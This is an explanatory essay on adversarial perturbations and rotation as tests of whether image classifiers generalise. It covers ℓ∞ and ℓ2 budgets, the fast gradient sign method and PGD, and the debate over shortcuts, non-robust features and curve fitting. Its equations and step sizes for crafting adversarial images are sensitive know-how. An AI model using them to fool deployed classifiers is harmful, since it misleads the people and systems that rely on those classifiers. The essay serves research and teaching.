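# Adversarial robustness and rotation invariance as tests of visual generalisation in deep networks

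## What do the two tests ask of a network?

An image-recognition network is adversarially robust if its answer stays correct when someone makes small changes to a picture's pixels to mislead it. It is rotation invariant if its answer stays the same when the picture, or the object in it, turns. Neither change alters what the picture shows, so both properties are part of visual generalisation, which is the ability to give the right answer when an image varies in ways that leave its content the same, including ways absent from training. Networks with excellent scores on standard test sets have failed both tests. Many researchers take these failures as a sign of curve fitting, which means learning a function that matches the training examples through statistical regularities, whether or not those regularities relate to what the image shows.

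### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a mathematical function from pictures to scores. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) rescales these values to the range from 0 to 1. The network turns them into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The scores add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities. The network computes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers by which the layers multiply, called weights, determine which picture gets which answer.

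Training sets the network's weights using a large collection of pictures with known labels. For each picture, the training program computes a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. If the network gives "dog" a score of 0.9 on a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. After many rounds, the average loss over the training pictures is small. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation. It minimises the average loss only on the training examples, so it does not directly control the network's answers on pictures very close to them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017)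 starts from the observation that this procedure often produces networks that small hostile changes to a picture can mislead.

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the picture, so each grid responds to the same local pattern, such as an edge, wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns, and the last layer produces the class scores.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, with every patch able to influence every other. It starts with almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) found that it needed training sets of 14 million to 300 million images to match or beat the best convolutional networks.

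A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. One widespread design connects a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, to a language model through a part called a projector. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that now runs through 2026, reports that the newest families, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, instead train a single network on images and text together.

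### The usual exam

A network with enough weights could memorise its training labels, so researchers test it on images it was not trained on. Most test results in this field come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The standard benchmark version of ImageNet contains web photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test.

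The held-back pictures deliberately come from the same source as the training pictures. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how the ImageNet team queried several image search engines for each class, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the object. For validation and testing, the team gathered further images by the same procedure and split them at random. If test pictures are a random draw from the same pool as the training pictures, the test score is a fair estimate of how the network will do on further pictures from that pool, and a network that has only memorised its training pictures will do badly.

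Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. It was already high by 2020, when Dosovitskiy and colleagues' best vision transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet and 99.50% on CIFAR-10.

The estimate applies only to the pool. If few photographers post upside-down buses, few will turn up in either half of the collection, and a network could get every one of them wrong while barely lowering its score. Pictures of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data are called out-of-distribution images. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) lists orientation, viewpoint, scale, background, lighting and blur among the ways they can differ from the training data. Spratling also points out that the border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is arbitrary, because every picture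 outside the training set is to some extent new to the network. That seems right, so "out-of-distribution" is best read as a matter of degree.

### The adversarial test

In the adversarial test, the tester takes a picture that the network labels correctly and looks for a permitted change to its pixels that makes the label wrong. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the resulting picture is an adversarial image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that a person cannot tell apart from it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported such images for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their examples included varied photographs that the network labelled "ostrich" after changes too slight to notice.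 On handwritten digits, their computed changes left no correct answers, whereas random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correct.

The word "permitted" needs an exact meaning, or the tester could just paint over the panda. Researchers therefore measure the size of a change and set a limit, the perturbation budget, written ε. Two measures dominate. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry for each colour value in the picture:

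- The ℓ∞ distance (read "ell-infinity") is the largest single entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. A budget in this measure caps how far each value may move and puts no cap on how many values move.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). A budget in this measure caps the total, which the tester may spread thinly over the whole picture or spend on a few pixels.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the budgets that most results refer to, which are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. It is the most widely used standardised benchmark for this test, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

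An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each colour value in a picture change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. An orange pixel with red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 40 may end up with red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48, so it stays orange. Every other pixel may change as well, each in its own direction. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 instead limits the combined size of all the changes. It allows a little over 2 steps per value if the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 127 steps, half the full range, if only one value changes.

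In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a reason for measuring changes with ℓ∞. An ordinary image file discards any difference in brightness finer than one step in 255, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Networks have failed even near this limit. Carlini and Wagner made one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, give wrong answers by changing only the last binary digit of the pixel values, a change of one step. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight steps. Croce and colleagues justify the customary budgets by saying that the true label should stay the same anywhere within them, which is a slightly weaker condition than being invisible.

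Carlini and Wagner say that no distance perfectly measures what looks similar to people. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small ℓp changes (a family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2) as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Researchers still use these distances because they are easy to state and to compute with.

A network passes the adversarial test on a given picture only if it labels the picture correctly after every change within the budget. Testers cannot try every change, because with 17 possible settings for each of 3,072 values, the number of permitted pictures has about 3,780 digits. Instead, they use the network's weights to calculate which changes will do the most damage. They then report robust accuracy, the share of test images still labelled correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. A stronger attack might find more failures, so the reported figure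 is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

### The rotation test

The rotation test also starts from a picture with a known correct label. The tester then rotates something, and what they rotate matters a good deal.

In-plane rotation turns the flat picture, like turning a photograph on a table. Everything except the corners stays in view. Out-of-plane rotation turns the object in space, so some parts disappear and others come into view, as when someone swivels a mug until its handle is hidden. A computer can produce an in-plane rotation from any image file, but an out-of-plane rotation generally requires new photographs or a three-dimensional model, because a single photograph does not show the far side of the object.

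A network's output can be invariant or equivariant to rotations of its input. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input is transformed, just as kitchen scales show the same weight whichever way round the loaf lies. Equivariance means that the output changes in a corresponding, predictable way, just as the shadow of a hand turns when the hand turns. For a function f and a transformation T, invariance is f(Tx) = f(x) and equivariance is f(Tx) = T′f(x), where T′ is the corresponding transformation of the output. A classifier's final answer should usually be invariant, because turning a mug does not change what it is. Inside the network, equivariance is often more useful because it preserves information about the position and orientation of objects. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, so moving a cat to the left in the image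 moves the pattern of responses to the left too. The sliding grids do not make these layers equivariant to rotations.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, put the in-plane test in a form comparable with the adversarial one. They rotated each picture about its centre by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted it by up to roughly a tenth of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. These limits serve as a budget that keeps the altered picture looking much like the original and avoids rotations that would change the right answer, such as the half-turn that makes a 6 into a 9. Rotating a digital picture also moves pixels between grid positions, so the software has to blend neighbouring values, and it leaves empty corners, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black in their standard set-up. The blending and the corners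 could in principle cause part of a network's trouble with rotated pictures.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The adversarial test uses changes that a person would hardly notice and that almost never arise by accident. Goodfellow and colleagues call these "intentionally worst-case perturbations" and contrast them with the shifts that engineers commonly add to training data because they occur in real pictures. Engstrom and colleagues draw a similar contrast with rotation, calling the usual pixel attacks contrived and remarking that one might suspect they matter only when there is a malicious attacker. Rotation can happen without an attacker, for example when a camera is tilted.

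Distance in pixels gives the reverse ranking. Spratling observes that two views of one object may have very little in common pixel by pixel and still be easy to identify, while an adversarial image is almost identical to its original but may be very hard for the network to label correctly. Rotating a picture of a chessboard by a quarter-turn, for example, makes every black square white and every white square black, which is as large a change as pixel values allow, yet the picture still shows a chessboard. The adversarial test therefore covers only images very close to the original in pixel distance, whereas even a slight rotation can take an image outside that range, so a network could do well on one test and badly on the other.

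The tests can also differ in how the tester picks the change. An adversarial score always rests on a search for the worst case. For rotation, Engstrom and colleagues tried several methods. The tester can apply one random turn and shift, which approximates what an ordinary user would meet, or try several and count only the one on which the network does worst. The tester can also search a whole grid, which in their case combined 31 angles with five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, giving 775 combinations per picture. A grid search is feasible because a turn with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, compared with thousands for a pixel attack, and the search requires no access to the network's weights.

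Random sampling and searching can give very different scores for the same network. Suppose a network labels a picture of a dog correctly at 30 of 31 angles and calls it a cat at the remaining one. A tester who draws angles at random will record about 97% accuracy for that picture, while one who searches all 31 for an error will record a failure.

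## Why would these failures show curve fitting rather than understanding?

Researchers who take the two failures as a lack of understanding rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever grasps what an image shows keeps the same answer as long as the content stays the same.
2. Invisible perturbations and rotations leave the content the same.
3. Networks change their answer after such perturbations and rotations.
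4. So the networks' high scores on ordinary test images rest on something other than the content.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from adversarial images in 2014 that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted house fronts with nothing behind them, because they work on naturally occurring images but fail on images that would almost never occur naturally. Later versions of the argument differ in how much they claim, and some are only loosely about images.

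### Clever Hans and the training space

Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot named cleverhans, their software for testing networks against adversarial images, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions. According to the software's documentation, Clever Hans had only learned to read social cues from the people around him, and he could not answer when he could not see their faces. Goodfellow and Papernot compare him to systems that score very well on test data from the same source as their training data but "do not actually understand the underlying task". They took the comparison from Bob Sturm, who had applied it to systems that analyse music.

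The comparison with Clever Hans is apt, but the experiment on him differed from the adversarial test. When his testers removed the cue, the horse failed the same questions he had answered before, so his earlier successes must have depended on the cue. An attacker who perturbs a picture adds something to it. The wrong answer shows that the network reacts to the addition, which is weaker evidence about how it labelled the original. A horse that could do arithmetic but was distracted by nods would still answer correctly without the cue, yet fail when a tester added a nod.

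Goodfellow's later statements are more cautious about what the adversarial test is for. Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) still wrote in *Breaking things is easy* that machine learning had not reached "true human-level performance", since even a trivial adversary could defeat most systems. But in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called the small-perturbation test a "toy game", valuable for basic research, and said that it should not be primarily about human perception. Testers would like to know how a classifier does on every possible input, but labelling them all by hand is slow and expensive. Keeping the change small lets testers reuse the original picture's label. On this account, premise 2 is mainly a convenience of measurement. Goodfellow also judges a system by whether it is correct rather than whether it resembles people, and ideally he wants one that is harder to fool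 than a human.

In a wider criticism, *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed networks that had mistaken yellow-and-black stripes for school buses, lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs and 3D-printed turtles for rifles. He wrote, "No healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle," which is close to premise 1.

Gary Marcus's explanation is that networks do well near their training examples, in a region he calls the training space, and badly outside it. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks correctly copied those numbers and some even numbers that weren't in the training set, but they failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write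 0" fit the training examples equally well.

This explanation fits rotation well. Marcus quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, on convolutional networks' difficulty with new viewpoints. These networks have built-in tolerance to shifts, but for other common transformations, either the number of pattern detectors or the number of labelled pictures must grow exponentially. The explanation fits adversarial images less well, because they are barely outside the training space when measured by pixel distance. Marcus still considers deep learning a valuable tool for perceptual classification where data are plentiful, and he mainly criticises people who expect it to do everything else.

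### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training and test sets but fails elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues used this idea to connect many failures that had seemed unrelated. Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned to classify them by location.

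At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures. The network could have classified them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test set with the same layout cannot show which rule it learned. People intend the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data or the training program specifies this.

If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network can label them by the grass and may then miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe the problem as a failure "to generalise in the intended direction", rather than a failure to generalise at all. For example, some networks confidently label abstract patterns "guitar", which is a kind of generalisation, but an unintended one. People still see the same category when an object is rotated or a little noise is added, but these changes can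 disturb the patterns a network relies on.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" says that adversarial images can "at least partly" be a consequence of shortcut learning, and that a successful attack indicates that something similar may be going on. It adapts Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology, to advise researchers never to credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. It adds that networks may still acquire such abilities. The advice is therefore a default assumption to use until a test has separated the explanations, and it does not replace that test.

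### Jo and Bengio's filtering experiment

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) took the sensitivity of convolutional networks to adversarial images as a sign that the networks do not learn high-level concepts, and asked how they could then do so well on new test pictures. They hypothesised that training and test photographs share many superficial statistical patterns, and that a network can score well by learning these. To test this, they needed pictures altered so that their statistics changed but people could still recognise them.

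They used Fourier filtering. Any digital picture is the sum of many wave patterns, which look like soft stripes of different widths and directions. Broad stripes, or low frequencies, carry large shapes and gradual shading, while narrow stripes, or high frequencies, carry fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy in the low and middle frequencies, so many of the narrow stripes can go without making the object unrecognisable. The filter converts a picture X into the strengths of its waves, F(X), multiplies each strength by the matching entry of a mask M, which is 1 or 0, and converts the result back into a picture:

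X′ = F⁻¹(F(X) ∘ M)

Jo and Bengio made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a set of photographed digits that are also 32 by 32 pixels:

- The low-frequency filter keeps the waves within a fixed radius of the centre of the frequency grid, where the broadest ones lie, and deletes the rest. The radius was 11 for CIFAR-10 and 4.25 for SVHN.
- The random filter deletes each wave with a probability of 10%. They drew this mask once and applied it to every picture.

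They then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers on the originals, on one of the filtered versions, or on all three together, and tested every network on all three test sets. The 200-layer networks had these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Errors on originals | Errors on low-frequency pictures | Errors on randomly filtered pictures | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
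| Originals | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 points |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 points |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 points |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 points |

Depth made little difference, since the 92-layer network trained on originals still had a gap of 20.21 points. On SVHN the gaps were smaller, at most 7.89 points. Jo and Bengio inferred that deep convolutional networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of high-level concepts. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but they thought those networks had probably acquired only a superficial robustness to the varied statistics, and that some other alteration might produce a new gap.

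The first row is good evidence that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses fine detail that people can apparently do without. Its errors more than quadrupled when that detail was removed. But it still labelled about 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly, when guessing would give 10%, so most of its success did not depend on the fine detail. In the second row, a network trained without the fine detail did almost as well on the original pictures as one trained with it. Networks of this design can therefore work from coarser information, and the training pictures influence which information they use.

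The inference has two weaknesses. First, Jo and Bengio show sample pictures as evidence that people can still recognise the objects, but they report no measurements of human accuracy. Second, if a gap is evidence of surface learning, closing it should be at least weak evidence against surface learning. They answer that another alteration may open another gap, but they could say this after any number of successes. They concede that comparing these networks with people is unfair, because people have seen far more variety in lighting and viewpoint.

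### What a failure proves

Suppose a network labels a photograph "bus" and a perturbed copy "ostrich". If premises 1 and 2 are true, something other than the image's content influences the network's answers. Step 4 can mean only that, or it can mean that the content plays no part in the network's high scores, which is a much stronger claim.

An adversarial failure can show that a classifier gives texture too much influence, but its ordinary successes may still rest mostly on shape. For example, a hypothetical classifier might add up evidence and answer "bus" whenever the total is above zero. On the original photograph, the vehicle's outline contributes +3 and the fine texture +1. An attacker lowers the texture's contribution to −4, which brings the total to −1 and makes the answer wrong. On the original photograph, the outline alone would have been enough for the right answer.

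Several writers come close to this reading. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) accepts that adversarial attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. It also reports an alternative view, that networks learn human concepts along with non-human ones that also predict the label reliably on ordinary pictures (the non-robust features of the next section). Its own criticism is that models often learn neither the relative importance of features nor their causal role.

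*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared training on skewed data with training on clean data and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. Shortcut learning was spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious cue, and deep layers mostly by forgetting the core features, which are those relevant to the intended task. If that is right, encoding spurious cues and forgetting core features are separate processes, and a failed test does not show how much of each occurred.

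A failure may even come from misunderstanding the label rather than the picture. *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) describes a hypothetical person in a foreign country who has to learn an unfamiliar word for "fire truck" from a large collection of pictures. She may settle on a different rule that gives the right answer on every test picture, perhaps "red vehicle" if all the fire trucks are red. Someone who works out her rule can alter the pictures and bring her success rate from 100% to 0%. She sees and understands the pictures perfectly well, but has misunderstood which of their properties the word refers to.

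More recent work disputes what fragile behaviour proves, but it mostly concerns language models or deep learning in general, so it bears on images only indirectly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can't infer from language models' unreliable behaviour that they lack mental states without substantive assumptions about what mental states are and what evidence would show general competence or the lack of it. Premise 1 contains an assumption of this kind, since someone could understand a picture and still answer wrongly for another reason. This possibility matters for the comparison with people.

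*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that networks relying on shortcuts have partial understanding. It treats shortcuts as more than memorisation because they often capture real regularities, though these do not fully generalise. Often the subject matter has a simple description, but the network can represent it only as a large patchwork of local pieces, which miss the more general structure. This reading fits Jo and Bengio's results best, since accuracy fell considerably but stayed far above chance.

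### What a pass proves

Passing a test is necessary for understanding if everything that understands would pass it, and sufficient if everything that passes it understands. Premise 1 is only that passing the two tests is necessary, and nothing in the argument implies that it is sufficient.

Passing both tests is not enough to show understanding. A function that answers "dog" to every picture is stable under rotation and perturbation, so testers have to count correct answers as well as unchanged ones. A less trivial example is a rule that sorts the stars and moons by counting pixels brighter than mid-grey and answering "star" when there are many. Under a perturbation budget of 8/255, white pixels stay at 247 or above and black ones at 8 or below, so the count cannot change. In-plane rotation hardly changes it, apart from some blending at the edges. The rule passes both tests without using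 shape, and it would mistake a large moon for a star.

A network can also pass a test because it was trained on the change being tested. Goodfellow notes that when the attacker moves first and the defender can train on the attacks, the defender usually wins. He considers this not much more interesting than ordinary data augmentation, which adds altered copies of pictures to the training set. A network that saw every object at every angle in training may handle rotated pictures without handling anything else that is new. A pass is therefore more informative when training did not include the change being tested.

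*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models can answer key questions about a concept correctly without understanding it, and questions whether widely trusted benchmarks are valid. In vision as in text, people infer a great deal from a right answer because they assume that the answerer reached it the way a person would.

### Which curve?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl used "curve fitting" in a different sense, to mean learning associations rather than causal knowledge. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he stood by his remark that "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". He did not mention perturbed or rotated images.

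Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out the contrast as three levels of question:

- Association asks what one observation indicates about another. In symbols it is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x.
- Intervention asks what would happen if we did something, P(y | do(x)). A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring one.
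- Counterfactuals ask what would have happened had things gone differently, for example whether a headache would have passed without the aspirin.

Data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Pearl puts deep learning on the first level. Some researchers had objected that curve fitting maximises fit, whereas deep learning is designed to avoid overfitting. Pearl replied that the objective does not matter as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside them.

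Labelling a photograph "cat" is a first-level task in this scheme, however well the network does it. A network that never failed either test would still be fitting a curve, so Pearl's remark does not depend on the failures. He told the interviewer that he was "very impressed" by how many problems curve fitting had solved. His paper likens machine learning to natural selection, which gave eagles and snakes "superb vision systems" without any mental model of the world. The tests do bear on the paper's argument that robustness to a changed environment requires a causal model, because associations alone cannot show which mechanisms have changed. If so, networks that learn only from passively collected pictures should keep failing when conditions change in new ways.

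*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) defends a version of this claim and applies it to shortcuts. A model may learn P(Y | X) when the target is P(Y | do(X)), and the two cannot be distinguished from observational data alone. The paper argues that more data, better architectures and standard regularisation (ways of discouraging overfitting) cannot fix this, and that only evidence from interventions can. This may be less of an obstacle for images, because someone who rotates a training picture and keeps its label is intervening on the orientation, and the network can learn from the result. Jo and Bengio's mixed training set varied the frequencies in a similar way, and the gap nearly closed.

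The blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) calls Pearl's remark an overstatement, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. A broader reply is that "curve fitting" is an accurate description but not a criticism. Every trained classifier is a function fitted to examples, even one that relies on shape and classifies every rotated bus correctly, so the useful question is which function it has learned. In the stars and moons example, rules based on shape, location or pixel count all fit the same data.

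This reply seems right for image recognition. The contrast in "curve fitting rather than understanding" is misleading here because a fitted function can generalise well or badly. Pearl could answer that no mapping from pictures to labels amounts to understanding, because understanding includes knowing what would happen if things were different, but neither test measures that knowledge. The tests can help establish whether the learned function depends on the content of a picture or on a cue that usually accompanies it.

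### What would count as evidence

Each step of the argument can be checked separately, and the last needs different experiments from the first three.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grasping the content keeps the answer stable | People keep their answers on the same altered pictures under comparable viewing conditions | People who plainly recognise the objects also change their answers |
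| 2. The changes leave the content the same | People who never saw the original give the altered picture its original label | The right label changes, as when a 6 becomes a 9, or the perturbation contains patterns that really do predict the new label |
| 3. Networks change their answers | Current networks lose much of their accuracy under the strongest attacks and at angles absent from training | Current networks stay close to their clean accuracy in both cases |
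| 4. High scores rest on something other than the content | Accuracy collapses when testers remove a suspected cue and keep the content | Accuracy holds when testers remove the suspected cues, including cues that nobody targeted in training |

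## How can an invisible change alter a network's answer?

An attacker who has a network's weights can find an adversarial perturbation with almost the same calculation that trained the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a small change in each colour value of the picture would affect the loss, and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

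### The gradient attack

The list of these responses, one per colour value, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, written ∇L. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in a one-step attack that they called the fast gradient sign method. For a picture x with correct label y, the adversarial image is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, +1 or −1. Suppose three colour values have gradients of +0.3, −0.002 and +0.05. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker raises the first and third values by 8 brightness steps and lowers the second by 8. The second value hardly affects the loss, but an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing the second doesn't reduce how far the others can move. If the loss were a linear function of the colour values, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more.

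Goodfellow and colleagues made an invisible change to a picture that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. They also attacked a network that misread fewer than 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. When they let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for people to read, the network misread 89.4% of them.

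In a deep network the loss does not change in exact proportion, and the gradient at the original picture may be a poor guide a few brightness steps away. Most attackers therefore take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. If a red value starts at 200 and the gradient keeps pushing it up, it reaches 208 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 210, so the projection sets it back to 208. If changes elsewhere in the picture then reverse the gradient for that value, the next step lowers it to 206. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually moves a fixed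 distance along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it is too long.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "plane", lowers the loss for "plane" instead of raising the loss for the correct label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran a 100-step attack of this kind on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. The network labelled 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Under attack its accuracy was 66.5% with a budget of 1/255, 3.7% with 3/255 and 0.7% with 8/255. (Benchmarks now use a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack.)

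An attacker does not always need the weights of the target network, because an adversarial image computed against one network often misleads another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. An explanation of adversarial images has to account for this transfer as well as for how small the changes are.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the simplest classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. Write w for the weights and δ for the perturbation. The score of the perturbed picture is

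w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

so the perturbation changes the score by w·δ. The attacker makes this as large as possible by setting δ = ε·sign(w), which moves every value in the direction of its weight. The score then grows by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 colour values. If every weight has a size of 0.01, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, then the change to each value adds 0.000314 to the score. Together, the changes add about 47. A two-class classifier that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way is 99.99% sure of its answer at a score of about 9, so a shift of 47 would easily overturn it.

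Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. The contributions mostly cancel, so the total averages zero and its typical size is 0.000314 × √150,528, or about 0.12. The two perturbations are equally large in every colour value, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far. That ratio is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the aligned change moves the score by about 0.96 and a random one typically moves it by about 0.017, a ratio of 55.

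This explains why a network may classify images correctly despite heavy random noise and still fail after an invisible change. It also predicts that training on random noise will not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly altered digits still got 86.2% or 90.4% of the one-step adversarial images wrong, depending on the type of noise, while a network trained on adversarial images got 17.9% wrong.

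Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like a single weighted sum when the input changes only slightly, because engineers build them from nearly linear components, which are easy to train. The success of a one-step attack is some evidence for this, and so is the similarity between different networks' mistakes. When a deep network and a simple one-layer classifier both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if both had learned similar weights.

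The linear argument is incomplete, though. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial images lie where a network is clearly not linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The argument also doesn't explain what the weights respond to. A classifier could base its score on thousands of faint but genuine signs of a panda, and an attacker could still reverse all of them at once. If linearity were the whole explanation, adversarial failures would show that a network adds up its evidence in a fragile way, but not whether that evidence relates to what the picture shows.

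### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the attacker reverses patterns that really do help to identify the objects. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over all pictures is zero. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

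where E stands for the average over pictures. It is robust if it stays useful after the attacker has done the most damage the budget allows:

E[min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures but can mislead it when an attacker makes a small change. Suppose some fine texture averages +0.3 in dog pictures and −0.3 in cat pictures, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 without visibly changing the picture. The attacker can then lower the average for dog pictures to −0.2, which points to "cat". Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will use both kinds.

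To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. They chose a target class for every training picture and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
3. They labelled the perturbed picture with the target class. A picture that plainly showed a bird might now have the label "cat".
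4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures.

In one version they chose the target class at random. In another they used the next class in order, so the target was "cat" for every bird and "truck" for every ship. They did the same with a reduced ImageNet of nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, limiting each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 3.

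| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The shifted labels are the harder test because everything visible in the training pictures was misleading. A network that had learned from visible shapes would have labelled every test bird a cat and scored close to zero. The new network labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly, so the perturbations must have carried information about cats that also applies to real cats.

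Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that PGD also adds faint traces of robust features, and trained a linear classifier that could use only those features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures after training on the random-label set, so robust features probably account for part of the 63.3% accuracy. After training on the shifted labels, it scored only 6.81%, below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted version.

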